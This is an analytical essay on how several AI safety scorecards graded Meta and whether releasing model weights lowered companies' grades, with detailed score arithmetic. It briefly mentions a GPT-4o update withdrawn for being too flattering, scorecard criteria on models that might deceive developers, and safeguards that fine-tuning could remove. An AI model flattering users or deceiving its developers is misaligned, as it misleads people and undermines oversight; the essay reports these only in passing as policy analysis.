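Three other scorecards have graded Meta, all before Muse Spark, when the company's flagship model was still open-weight. A 2023 review of safety policies ranked it last of six companies. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, gave it 5% in July 2025. Meta came first in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index with a score of 54, but its score had fallen to 31 by 2025.

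### The 2023 review of safety policies

On October 27, 2023, shortly before hosting an AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of the most advanced models. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* checked those policies against the recommendations. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues wrote it for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge. Fifteen people did the scoring. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might have met, and none for the rest, so a perfect score was 84.

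Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75%, OpenAI 74% and Amazon 58%. Meta got 48%, an F on the reviewers' scale. It did well on research into AI risks but lost points mainly in two sections, one on preventing and monitoring misuse and one titled "Security controls including securing model weights."

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues don't say in the review which security practices Meta failed, but they connect the lost points to the debate over open release. Meta's policy suggests why. Meta promised to restrict access to its unreleased weights, watch for insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. It made no such promises for released weights, which it could hardly protect in these ways. But Meta's answer on security was also short and general, so it may have lost some of these points for vagueness.

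The misuse section is more clearly connected to openness. The government acknowledged in its guidance that developers of open models can't use many of the methods it recommends. A company that released its flagship model's weights would therefore struggle to get full marks, however carefully it wrote its policy. Preparing to roll back and withdraw a model quickly was one of the hardest practices for such a company, but none of the six companies followed it, so it explains little of Meta's low rank.

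Openness probably doesn't explain the whole gap with Google DeepMind either. Meta scored about 40 points and Google DeepMind 63. Closing that gap would take at least twelve practices. The government's nine sections averaged fewer than five practices each, so unless the two on security and misuse were unusually long, Meta must have fallen behind in others too.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Leverhulme review, runs AI Lab Watch, which grades companies on their preparation for extreme risks. Stein-Perlman says the scores and weights are largely judgment calls, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* admits to not feeling "great about the numbers." The scores are still useful for seeing which practices separate Meta from the leader.

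Multiplying each category's weight by the company's score gives the points it contributed to the total in July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Meta's score | Meta's points | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% | 0 | 1.4 |
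| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% | 0 | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.6 | 27.5 |

Meta got about 85% of its points from boosting safety research. This category covers a company's own published research on extreme risks and the help it gives outsiders, such as mentoring or deep access to its models. Released weights are a form of deep access, since researchers can examine a model's internals and retrain it without asking permission. Stein-Perlman seems to have agreed, since the release of the Llama weights was Meta's only entry in *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a July 2024 list of what companies had done besides publishing research.

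However, releasing the weights probably earned Meta only a small part of its 28%. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also released its best model's weights, scored 8% in the same category. If Stein-Perlman gave both companies the same credit for releasing weights, that credit added at most 1.1 points to Meta's total, and most of the other 2.8 points presumably came from published research. Microsoft had no entry on the 2024 list and still scored 15%, which also suggests that publications earned substantial credit.

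Openness also explains little of the 23-point gap between Meta and Anthropic. Risk assessment accounts for half of it. Misuse prevention and security, where an open developer might expect to lose the most, together account for less than 2 points, because Anthropic also scored badly on them. In the 2024 list, Stein-Perlman wrote that all past releases of weights "seem fine," but that releasing weights would probably become dangerous as models improved. Stein-Perlman's complaint about Meta was that it assessed risks poorly and had no plan for basing release decisions on the results.

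### A transparency score that fell by half

A company can score well on Stanford's disclosure index without reporting much about safety. In 2023, Hugging Face came second with 53 points despite scoring 0% on both risks and mitigations (Lazzaro, 2023, *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 40 |
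| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Open developers scored much higher than closed ones in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, mostly because of what they published alongside the weights. Stanford CRFM found that open developers scored 53% on "upstream" indicators, which cover the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, while closed developers scored 9%. The gap was smaller on indicators about the model itself (51% to 39%) and about its distribution and use (49% to 43%). A year later, the median open developer still scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

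Meta then published less. With Llama 2, the model graded in 2023, it had released a research paper that explained at length how it fine-tuned the model and tested it for safety. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which contains Meta's answers about Llama 4 and the reason for each score, cites the model card, blog posts and licenses but no research paper. Meta got 7 of the 34 upstream points. It didn't name its main public datasets, its licensed sources or the models it used to generate training data, and it didn't describe how it filtered the data.

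Releasing the weights earned Meta one point directly. It also helped with a few others, such as the indicator on intermediate tokens (the text a model produces while working toward an answer), because anyone running Llama 4 can see all of its output. But when asked how much time and computing power the model needs for a standard task, Meta replied that any developer could measure this. The scorers gave Meta no points because the indicator required it to publish the figures itself. The rule is reasonable for an index of disclosure, though it means a company gets no credit for making a fact easy to discover.

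Some of the other rules seem too strict. Meta reported that training Llama 4 Maverick took 2.38 million hours on chips with a peak power of 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1,700 megawatt-hours, yet Stanford CRFM withheld the point for energy use because Meta stated power rather than energy. Meta lost four more points for similarly incomplete figures on computing power, hardware and training time. Even with all five points, it would have scored 36, which is below the average.

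The stricter 2025 indicators probably explain some of Meta's 29-point fall, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points under the same rules. Meta went from first to last among the six companies graded in all three editions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that two other open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30. An open developer could evidently still score very well if it documented its work.

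### Did the index favor hosted products?

Researchers who build open models objected to the first edition. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. A hosted service such as ChatGPT has users, terms of service and an operator who can monitor its use. A model released for download may have none of these, but it lost points for not describing them.

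Their main example was Hugging Face, which was graded on BLOOM-Z, a model from an open research project. The model's developers couldn't say how many people it affected or which industries used it, and monitoring users to find out would have violated their principles. The critics counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to such a model. They also found what they considered plain errors, such as a point withheld for information that was in the project's paper, and calculated a corrected score of 85%. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, as they disclosed in the version on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models.

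In a private reply, which the critics quoted in part, the index team said that developers who release weights could score on six indicators, including full access to the model, a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights, so only one point out of 100 depended on releasing them. They had at first overlooked that point and corrected their post. On user data, the team said it would give credit to a developer that stated it didn't store or sell any. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny practices nobody suspected them of.

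Closed developers should in theory find it much easier to report how people use their models, but *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, the team's public account of its results, reports "no substantive difference" between open and closed developers on those indicators. This is evidence that the criteria didn't badly hurt open developers' scores in practice, but it doesn't show that the criteria were neutral, because open developers may have been more forthcoming about everything else. Closed developers did score higher on average on usage policies, rules for model behavior and documentation for people building on the model, which are some of the areas the critics complained about.

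The objection is stronger for BLOOM-Z than for Meta, which is an open developer but also runs an enormous hosted service. In 2025, the index team asked Meta which of its products used Llama 4 most, and Meta answered only "Meta's Family of Apps." It said that its assistant had a billion monthly users but didn't break the figure down by app. Meta presumably knew these details, though a research group might not have.

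The 2025 rules also let open developers earn points on some questions about matters outside their control. A company could earn points by saying it had no data on outside products that used its model, or on business customers. It could also earn the point on preventing theft of the weights by saying it took no such measures. Meta left all three answers blank. The critics' arithmetic about the weights is still correct, however, because the 2025 edition again had only one indicator that required their release.

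### Agreement and disagreement

In 2025 every scorer that looked for evidence of risk testing at Meta found little. The Stanford team gave Meta no points for reporting test results on the risks it had listed, or for naming outside testers. Stein-Perlman gave it 1% for risk assessment, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a D. They all judged the same thin documentation for Llama 4, so their agreement confirms only that Meta published little.

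The graders disagreed more about Meta's safety framework. SaferAI praised its threat modeling, and the Stanford team awarded a point because it set thresholds for unacceptable risk, but Stein-Perlman gave Meta 0% for planning and 2% for preventing scheming. The grades differ partly because the framework then covered only misuse, whereas more than a fifth of Stein-Perlman's total score concerns models that might deceive their developers.

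Meta's scores moved in opposite directions on the two scorecards with several editions. Its score from the Future of Life Institute rose between December 2024 and December 2025, while its transparency score from Stanford fell to about half its 2024 level. Meta published its first safety framework, which accounted for much of its gain with the Institute but earned it only one point from Stanford. It also published less about how it built its flagship model, which affects dozens of Stanford's indicators but few of the Institute's.

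The scorers also treated released weights differently. The Leverhulme reviewers linked them to Meta's lost points, while the Stanford team gave a point for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta's public weights as a form of access for safety researchers, in the same row as Anthropic's decision to give one outside researcher the same access as an employee. But the institute's panel that summer criticized Meta for releasing the weights.

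## Which criteria count open release against a company, and how much can they change a grade?

Only one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index counts releasing a flagship model's weights as a weakness, and another counts it as a benefit. None of SaferAI's 65 criteria deducts points for it, though a few are easier to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers. If reviewers weighed indicators equally in December 2025, the one that penalizes open release lowered Meta's score by about 0.1 points, too little to change its grade.

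### Mistral's complaint

The French company Mistral came last in the July 2026 edition with a score of 0.33. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it complained that the Future of Life Institute's method works against developers of open models. Mistral argued that businesses can fine-tune its models as they like and add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else, and said that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on those companies' power. Axios quoted no such complaint from Meta, whose flagship model was closed by then.

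Mistral didn't name a criterion in the statement. A scorecard could put an open developer at a disadvantage in three ways:

- **Direct deduction:** a criterion takes points off for releasing weights.
- **Hosting requirement:** a criterion calls for something only a company that runs its own model can do, such as banning a user.
- **Reviewer's discretion:** a reviewer who dislikes open release gives lower grades, whatever the written criteria say.

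Readers can look for deductions and hosting requirements in the published criteria and estimate their effect on a grade. They have much less information about a reviewer's private judgment.

Mistral is right that none of the index's indicators gives a developer credit for controls that its customers add. If a hospital downloads a Mistral model and puts strict filters around it, Mistral's score doesn't improve. But those filters only affect the hospital's copy, and the one indicator that counts against released weights is about what other people can do with their copies.

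### The indicator on fine-tuning

The indicator is called Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning and belongs to the Current Harms domain. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 definition distinguishes between letting customers fine-tune a model on the company's platform, "where core safety filters remain active", and releasing the full weights, in which case users can potentially disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place". Tamper-resistant controls are built to survive changes that a user makes to the weights.

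The indicator therefore counts open release against a company only if the weights lack tamper-resistant safeguards. This condition has made no practical difference so far, because the Institute's staff recorded no such safeguards for any company's model in July 2025, December 2025 or 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's entry for Meta changed when Meta's flagship model changed. In July 2025 the institute recorded that Meta had fully released Llama 4 Maverick with no tamper-resistant safeguards, and it repeated this almost word for word in December. In 2026 the entry for Muse Spark began with "Frontier model weights protected", as did the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba. Staff added that Meta had earlier released the Llama models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

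Staff added that remark inconsistently. In December 2025 they also applied it to the smaller open models from OpenAI and Google. In 2026 they still listed open models from both companies but dropped the remark, although nothing in the entries suggests that either company had begun to use such safeguards. They kept it for Meta, xAI and Alibaba, so a reviewer comparing the six companies with closed flagships would have seen it beside only those three.

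If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weight release, staff applying the definition also treat both as "not publicly accessible", which is the favorable assumption under this indicator. This assumption is reasonable for weights, because a company can't offer them to the public in secret. It is less convincing for hosted fine-tuning, which a company could sell to selected customers without announcing it. By contrast, a company that publishes nothing about its tests for dangerous capabilities usually gets a worse grade.

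The evidence on hosted fine-tuning is thin in another way. Staff noted, citing Amazon, that safety mitigations were in place for customers who fine-tune Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku model through Amazon. They did not report whether anyone had tried to defeat those mitigations. The evidence in a closed developer's favor may therefore be its business partner's word, whereas anyone can check the evidence against an open developer.

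Mistral could also have objected that the indicator is in the wrong domain. The Institute says Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but under this indicator staff recorded what Meta had released, not any harm that people had done with altered copies of Llama. The indicator therefore measures opportunity for harm, which may well belong in a safety grade but fits poorly under Current Harms.

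### Indicators that reward openness, and a probable error

Released weights are an advantage on the User Privacy indicator, which is in the same domain. Staff record whether a company trains on users' conversations and other inputs by default, and whether customers can run the flagship model on their own computers, which keeps sensitive data away from the developer. In 2026 all nine companies trained on user inputs by default in at least some products, so private hosting was one of the few differences between them.

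Releasing Llama 4 hurt Meta on one indicator and helped it on another. The July 2025 panel's mixed comments on open release reflected both effects.

In 2026, staff seem to have made a mistake in the row on private hosting. If the entries are read in column order, Meta's is "Yes", the same as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's. But Meta had not released Muse Spark's weights, as staff had correctly noted two pages earlier. They most likely forgot to update an entry from when Llama 4 was Meta's flagship. A reviewer who relied on both pages would have credited Meta both with protecting its weights and with making them available.

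The row also has only eight entries for nine companies. The entries match the companies' actual releases if the missing one is Mistral's, in the last column. Mistral had fully released the weights of its flagship, Large 3, so it should have had a "Yes" too. Mistral, which complained about the treatment of open models, may therefore have missed the credit it was due for openness.

Neither slip can have changed the grade much. Private hosting is half of one of the nine indicators in a domain that makes up a sixth of the total. With equal weights throughout, it is worth at most 0.04 points.

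Openness can also help a company's grade in the Existential Safety domain. In 2025, the Institute listed Meta's public weights there as support for outside researchers.

Open release may also help a company's grade indirectly. Muse Spark was the only flagship in 2026 with no results under any of the four benchmark indicators. Staff didn't explain the gap, but Meta's limits on access may have left independent testers with no practical way to run the benchmarks. All three flagships with open weights had results, but so did the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that some form of public access is enough, even without open weights. Meta's tight restrictions on Muse Spark avoided a bad entry under one indicator, but they may also have prevented good entries under the four benchmark indicators.

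### Indicators that suit companies with their own servers

The watermarking criterion seems to require a company to host its own models. Staff consider whether the company marks its models' output so that others can recognize it as AI-generated. Google's SynthID watermarks text by influencing which words the model picks. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls that step and could leave the watermark out, so the developer can't guarantee it.

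The 2026 entries don't follow this pattern, however. Staff found no text watermark for Anthropic, Meta or xAI, whose flagship models were all closed, and OpenAI had developed one but not deployed it. They credited DeepSeek and Z.ai, which release their weights, because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. In its hosted products, Meta does add visible labels and hidden watermarks to realistic images that people make with Meta AI.

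The new indicator on major safety incidents gives companies credit for responding well, and a company that hosts its own models has more ways to respond than one that releases them openly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can withdraw a model worldwide or restrict what it does. It had withdrawn an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Anthropic banned the accounts of hackers who had used its coding tool. Meta could not withdraw or restrict a copy of Llama that someone runs on their own machine, or ban that person from using it.

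But a company that published weights and ran no service would probably have fewer incidents traced to it. Meta's entry concerns allegations that it let minors use romantic and sexual chatbots in its own products. Meta says the allegations misrepresent the facts. The indicator is too new to explain the grades Meta received while its flagship model was open.

A company with no product of its own would also have trouble with the indicator on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its deployed models, because it would have none to publish. This does not excuse Meta, which runs a very large AI service.

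### SaferAI's criteria

The SaferAI criteria most likely to disadvantage an open developer cover containment measures (security against the theft or escape of a model) and deployment measures (safeguards against misuse). Both groups are in risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total score. Each makes up 35% of a section that is half of risk treatment, so each is worth about 4.4% of a company's score.

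To score well on containment, a company must describe how it will secure models at each level of danger and show that these measures are enough. An open developer can do this for models it considers too dangerous to release, so openness doesn't excuse Meta's score of 10% for describing such measures.

The models that Meta planned to release are a harder case. For models of moderate risk, Meta wrote in its first framework that "security measures will depend on the release strategy". Stelling and colleagues asked for more detail on this point and gave Meta 75% for its security targets overall. Meta could add little about guarding weights that anyone may download, so this looks like a penalty for openness, though a very small one. The criterion is worth 0.85% of the total, and full marks would have added 0.2 percentage points to Meta's 21%.

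Deployment measures are less favorable to open developers. Stelling and colleagues list filters on inputs and outputs, safety fine-tuning, monitoring of use, refusal training, and checks on customers' identity as examples. Only safety fine-tuning and refusal training can be included in released weights.

These are examples rather than requirements, but they match what OpenAI did, which received the highest score for safeguard targets (75%). It had set separate targets for resisting attempts to trick the model, detecting harmful use, and limiting access to trusted users. A developer that gives its weights to everyone can set only the first kind of target, and users may still fine-tune the resistance away.

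Another criterion grades a company's policy on halting development. To get full marks, the company must also explain how it would take a model out of use, which Meta couldn't do for downloaded copies of Llama. This put Meta at little or no disadvantage to its rivals. OpenAI's framework didn't address withdrawal either, and both companies got 50%, the highest score.

At least one criterion is as demanding for closed developers as for open ones. SaferAI wants all companies, including those that plan to keep their weights secret, to test models as thoroughly as a real attacker would, for example by using a version without trained refusals in case someone obtains the weights.

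If Meta had received the best score that any company earned in each group, 74% for containment and 40% for deployment, its total would rise by 3.5 points to about 24.5%, roughly level with G42 in third place. This estimate overstates the penalty for open release, because it includes points Meta lost for other reasons, such as the missing security measures.

The Institute's Safety Frameworks domain also uses these criteria. If its reviewers used SaferAI's weights, a company that went from zero to full marks on either group would raise its overall score by 0.03 points.

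### What the fine-tuning indicator could have cost Meta

The December 2025 edition is a good one to test because Llama 4 was still Meta's flagship and Meta scored close to its nearest rivals. Meta scored 1.10, Z.ai 1.12 and xAI 1.17.

The Current Harms domain had seven indicators before the Institute added two in 2026, for a total of nine. If reviewers weighed the seven equally, the fine-tuning indicator was a seventh of the domain, which was itself a sixth of the total, so the indicator counted for 1/42 of the total. The top grade is worth 4.3 points, so going from zero to full marks on this indicator would have added 4.3/42, or about 0.10 points.

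The table shows this result alongside results under several other assumptions. All are calculated as if Meta received no credit for the indicator, so they overstate the indicator's effect if reviewers gave Meta partial credit.

| Assumption for December 2025 | Change | Meta's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | | 1.10 | D |
| Reviewers ignore the indicator | about +0.04 | 1.14 | D |
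| Full marks, but no credit for private hosting | +0.05 | 1.15 | D |
| Full marks, equal weights | +0.10 | 1.20 | D |
| Full marks, indicator carries half the domain | +0.36 | 1.46 | D+ |
| A+ for the whole domain | at most +0.50 | at most 1.60 | D+ |

With equal weighting, full marks on the indicator would have moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, past Z.ai and xAI, without changing its grade. This assumes that only Meta's score improved, for example because it kept Llama 4 closed. If reviewers had instead stopped penalizing any company for releasing weights, Z.ai would also have gained 0.10, since it too had released its flagship without tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai would then have scored 1.22 and Meta 1.20, putting Meta fifth. xAI would have been sixth, because its flagship was already closed and its score would not have changed.

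Meta would probably have gained less than 0.10 by closing the model, because it would also have lost its credit for private hosting. If that credit was worth half of the privacy indicator, the net gain would have been 0.05, enough to pass Z.ai but not xAI.

A critic who thinks the criterion is unfair would presumably want reviewers to ignore released weights, not to reward Meta as if it had protected them. Leaving out the indicator and averaging the other six may therefore be a better comparison than giving Meta full marks, and it would have added only about 0.04.

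Nobody outside the panel knows the actual weights, and each reviewer could choose different ones. Meta would have reached a D+ only if the indicator had counted for about 28% of the domain grade, twice an equal share. A reviewer who thought release was the most important fact about Llama 4 might well have given it that much weight.

The fine-tuning indicator seems unlikely to have counted for half of the Current Harms grade. Meta got a D+ in that domain, which is worth at least 1.3 points. If half of the grade came from an indicator on which Meta scored zero, the other six must have averaged at least 2.6, just short of a B-. That is hard to reconcile with the mixed benchmark results and weak resistance to attacks that the previous panel had seen for the same model. With that weighting, full marks for fine-tuning would also have given Meta a B+ or better for the domain, but no company got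 more than a B- there in 2026.

Even if reviewers had given Meta an A+ for all of Current Harms, its overall grade would have been a D+, as the last row of the table shows. That result doesn't depend on any guess about weights within the domain. The fine-tuning indicator could have lowered Meta's ranking by a place or two, and possibly its grade by one step, but it can't be the main reason for the D.

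The same calculation still gives Mistral an F. In 2026 the indicator's equal share was 1/54 of the total, so full marks would have raised Mistral from 0.33 to 0.41. If the indicator had carried half the domain, Mistral would have reached 0.69, which is also an F. Mistral failed five of the six domains, and the Institute advised it to publish a safety framework, take existential safety seriously and do better on benchmarks. Among the eight companies with benchmark results, Mistral had the worst overall result on all four collections. Those benchmarks test models as released, so the results can't be explained by people later removing safeguards.

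### What reviewers can add on their own

These calculations cover only what the Institute wrote down. Reviewers can consider openness in any domain, and some of the grading scales give them room to do so. For Risk Assessment in 2026, a C meant that serious harms were "mostly controlled" and a D that they were "poorly controlled". A reviewer who believes that nobody can control a model after its release could justify a D even if the developer had tested the model carefully.

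This could matter more than the fine-tuning indicator. If every reviewer had lowered Meta's grades by one step in all six domains because of its openness, Meta would have lost about 0.3 points, three times the effect of the indicator with equal weights. An outsider couldn't detect this from the criteria.

The 2025 comments on Meta's open releases suggest that openness influenced some judgments that year. There is less sign of this in 2026, when DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all had open flagships. The Future of Life Institute quoted dozens of remarks from reviewers in its discussion of the results, and none objected to releasing model weights, but the institute chose which remarks to publish. If it anonymously published how heavily each reviewer weighted the fine-tuning indicator, it would be much easier to tell whether openness affected the grades.

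## Do companies that release their weights get lower grades?

Companies that release their weights do get lower grades on average. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the six companies with closed flagship models averaged 1.63, and the three with open ones averaged 0.56. But most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead the ranking and have closed flagships. In the December 2025 edition, open and closed developers among the other companies both averaged 1.08. Meta and OpenAI each changed what they released between editions, but so much else changed at the same time that their scores don't show the effect of releasing weights.

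### The ranking in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute also graded eight of these nine companies in December 2025. Only Meta changed whether its flagship was open between the two gradings.

| Company | Flagship in July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Current Harms, December 2025 | Current Harms, July 2026 | Returned 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
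| OpenAI | Closed | 2.31 | 2.28 | C- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Closed (open in 2025) | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | Open | 1.12 | 0.88 | D | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba | Closed | 0.98 | 0.87 | D+ | C- | No |
| xAI | Closed | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Open | 1.02 | 0.47 | D+ | D- | No |
| Mistral | Open | – | 0.33 | – | F | No |

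The four highest scores went to companies with closed flagships, and the two lowest to companies with open ones. If openness had nothing to do with the grades, the three open companies would rank this low or lower in only 4 of the 84 ways to place three companies among nine, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The same calculation for December 2025, when Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek had open flagships, gives 7 in 56, or one in eight. This doesn't establish that openness lowers grades, because companies that choose to release their weights may differ from the rest in other ways.

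Without the three leaders, the 2026 gap shrinks from 1.07 to 0.39 points. Part of the remaining gap comes from changes in which companies were in each group. Meta counted as open in December but as closed in July, when it had the best score outside the top three. Mistral joined the index as an open developer and came last. If Meta had stayed in the open group and Mistral had not joined, the open developers outside the top three would have averaged 0.89 and the closed ones 0.76.

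Alibaba's classification is also debatable. Its best model, Qwen 3.5 Max, is closed, but the company releases the weights of many others, and Stanford's transparency researchers counted it as an open developer. Moving Alibaba to the open group would widen the overall gap slightly, to 1.15 points.

The fine-tuning indicator does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, because the gap is not largest in Current Harms, the domain that contains the indicator. In the decimal scores that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, closed developers led open ones by 0.33 in Current Harms, compared with 0.92 in Safety Frameworks and 0.98 in Risk Assessment, where no indicator penalizes a company for releasing weights. In its summary of that edition, the institute attributed the leaders' advantage mainly to fuller disclosure, better evidence of safety processes and more consistent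 testing.

The 2026 Current Harms grades are even harder to explain by openness. Outside the top three, the closed developers received a C-, a D- and an F, and so did the open ones. Z.ai got its C- with fully released weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards, two steps above a D, its grade in December. One likely reason is its result on AIR-Bench, the test of refusals, which rose from 0.55 to 0.94, the highest of the eight companies with results. (The earlier result was for GLM-4.5-Air, not the flagship, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.)

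### Region, money and a survey

For *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) asked two people from the Future of Life Institute about the pattern: its chair, MIT professor Max Tegmark, and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence. Both cautioned against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed models. As a counterexample, the article says that xAI, an American company with a closed model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company with an open one, scored nearly the same.

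Tegmark said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest," but wouldn't speculate about which. He drew a different lesson from the three failing companies, which come from three continents.

Tegmark and Nong have an interest in defending the index, and the example is weaker than it sounds because xAI scored 0.18 points more than DeepSeek, which is close to the 0.22 that Meta gained between editions. A better example is Z.ai, which outscored xAI by 0.23 despite having an open flagship. Wealth doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since Meta and Alibaba are huge companies that have scored far below Anthropic.

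Region is a more serious complication. In July 2026 every open flagship came from China or France, and Alibaba's was the only closed one from outside the United States and Britain. A penalty for openness would therefore look almost the same in the grades as an advantage for American companies. The Future of Life Institute warned in July 2025 that the norms it grades companies on, self-governance and information sharing, are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, which gives companies there less reason to write voluntary policies.

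Comparing companies within a country removes some of this problem. In China, Alibaba kept its flagship closed and scored 0.98 in December 2025, behind both Z.ai (1.12) and DeepSeek (1.02). In July 2026, it scored 0.01 below Z.ai and 0.40 above DeepSeek. In the 2026 evidence, the Future of Life Institute listed survey answers about incident response under Alibaba, even though Alibaba hadn't returned the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which the Institute praised for its incident response. If so, Z.ai may have deserved a somewhat better grade relative to Alibaba.

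In the United States, the closest comparison is between Meta and xAI. Meta had an open flagship model in the first three editions and trailed xAI in all of them, by 0.10, 0.17 and 0.07 points. The fine-tuning indicator could produce gaps of about that size. But xAI never got a better letter grade than Meta in Current Harms, and in December 2025 Meta led that domain by 0.76 points. xAI's most consistent advantage was in sharing information, where it got a C, a C+ and a C to Meta's F, D and D-.

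Meta overtook xAI in 2026. Meta returned the Institute's survey that year, while xAI for the first time did not. Meta's Information Sharing grade rose to a D+, and xAI's fell to a D. Meta finished 0.67 points ahead overall, but 0.52 points of the 0.74-point swing came from the fall in xAI's score.

Returning the survey separates high scores from low ones better than openness does. The five companies that returned it in July 2026 took the first five places, and the same was true in December 2025. This doesn't mean that returning the survey raised their scores, because companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also came first and third in July 2025, apparently without returning it. Still, the 2026 ranking is better evidence of a penalty for ignoring the survey than of a penalty for openness.

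### An uncertain case from 2024

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) a score of 1.11 and Meta 0.65. The Institute's summary doesn't record whether Zhipu's flagship model was open. If it was closed, the result fits a penalty for openness, but if it was open, something else explains the 0.46-point gap between two open developers.

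The domain grades suggest that openness had little effect in either direction. Transparency and Communication, in which Zhipu received a C and Meta an F, accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 0.46-point gap between them. Zhipu's grade in Current Harms was only one step higher than Meta's, which adds about 0.05 points to the gap.

### Meta before and after it closed its flagship

Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 after it stopped releasing its flagship model's weights. The other seven companies graded in both editions didn't change whether they released their flagships' weights, and their scores all fell, by 0.01 to 0.55 points. Closing the model could therefore look like the reason Meta improved.

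Closing the flagship probably doesn't explain Meta's improvement. Meta's grade fell in Current Harms, which lowered its overall score by between 0.05 and 0.11 points. All of its improvement came from the other five domains, whose indicators don't treat released weights as a weakness. Closing the flagship could have helped in those domains if reviewers had privately held Meta's openness against it, but Meta's fuller reporting and the returned survey are simpler explanations.

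The fall in Current Harms isn't good evidence that openness had helped Meta, either. DeepSeek fell by the same two steps, from D+ to D-, while its flagship stayed open. Meta's two grades also rest on very different evidence:

| Evidence on Meta in Current Harms | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmark collections | Mostly middling results | No results |
| Fine-tuning | Flagship weights released | Flagship weights protected |
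| Watermarking and user privacy | Mixed record | Almost the same entries |
| Safety incidents | Not an indicator | Lawsuit over chatbots and minors |
| Military use | Not an indicator | Defense use of Llama and work on battlefield headsets |

The missing results had not been holding Meta back badly. Llama 4 Maverick's December results were mostly middling, much as in July, and it came fifth of eight on the Center for AI Safety's tests, which the July panel hadn't seen.

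The new evidence mostly predates Muse Spark. New Mexico's court filings about chatbots and minors became public in January 2026, three months before Meta launched the model. Meta had made Llama available to American defense agencies in November 2024 and to more allied governments in September 2025, arguing that open models suit this work because agencies can download and fine-tune them on classified data. The panel therefore first saw evidence about a use of Meta's open weights in the edition that graded a closed flagship. That evidence may not have affected the grade much, since the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

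A rough calculation suggests that Meta received little credit for closing the model. If reviewers ignored the four missing benchmarks and weighted the other five indicators equally, full marks for protecting the weights would have added 0.86 points to the domain score. Meta's D- means its whole score was below 1.0, so the other four indicators together would have added less than 0.14, barely above straight Fs. Reviewers probably gave Meta less than full marks for its closed weights, treated the missing benchmarks as failures, or counted the incidents much more heavily, but the published grades don't show which.

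### OpenAI after it released open models

OpenAI made a smaller change in the opposite direction. In August 2025, between the second and third editions, it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss but kept its flagship closed. Its overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31, but its Current Harms grade fell from B to C-.

The lower grade in Current Harms lowered OpenAI's overall score by at least 0.2 points, so the other five domains must have added more than 0.4. In Risk Assessment, for example, OpenAI rose from a C to a B. The open models can't have lowered the company's grades much across all domains, but they might still explain the drop in Current Harms.

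The index's treatment of gpt-oss makes it doubtful that companies get lower grades for releasing weights. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI had protected its frontier weights, then listed the two gpt-oss models as "non-frontier". Google received a similar entry for Gemma, its family of open models. If reviewers followed the indicator's emphasis on flagship models, neither company would have lost much on it.

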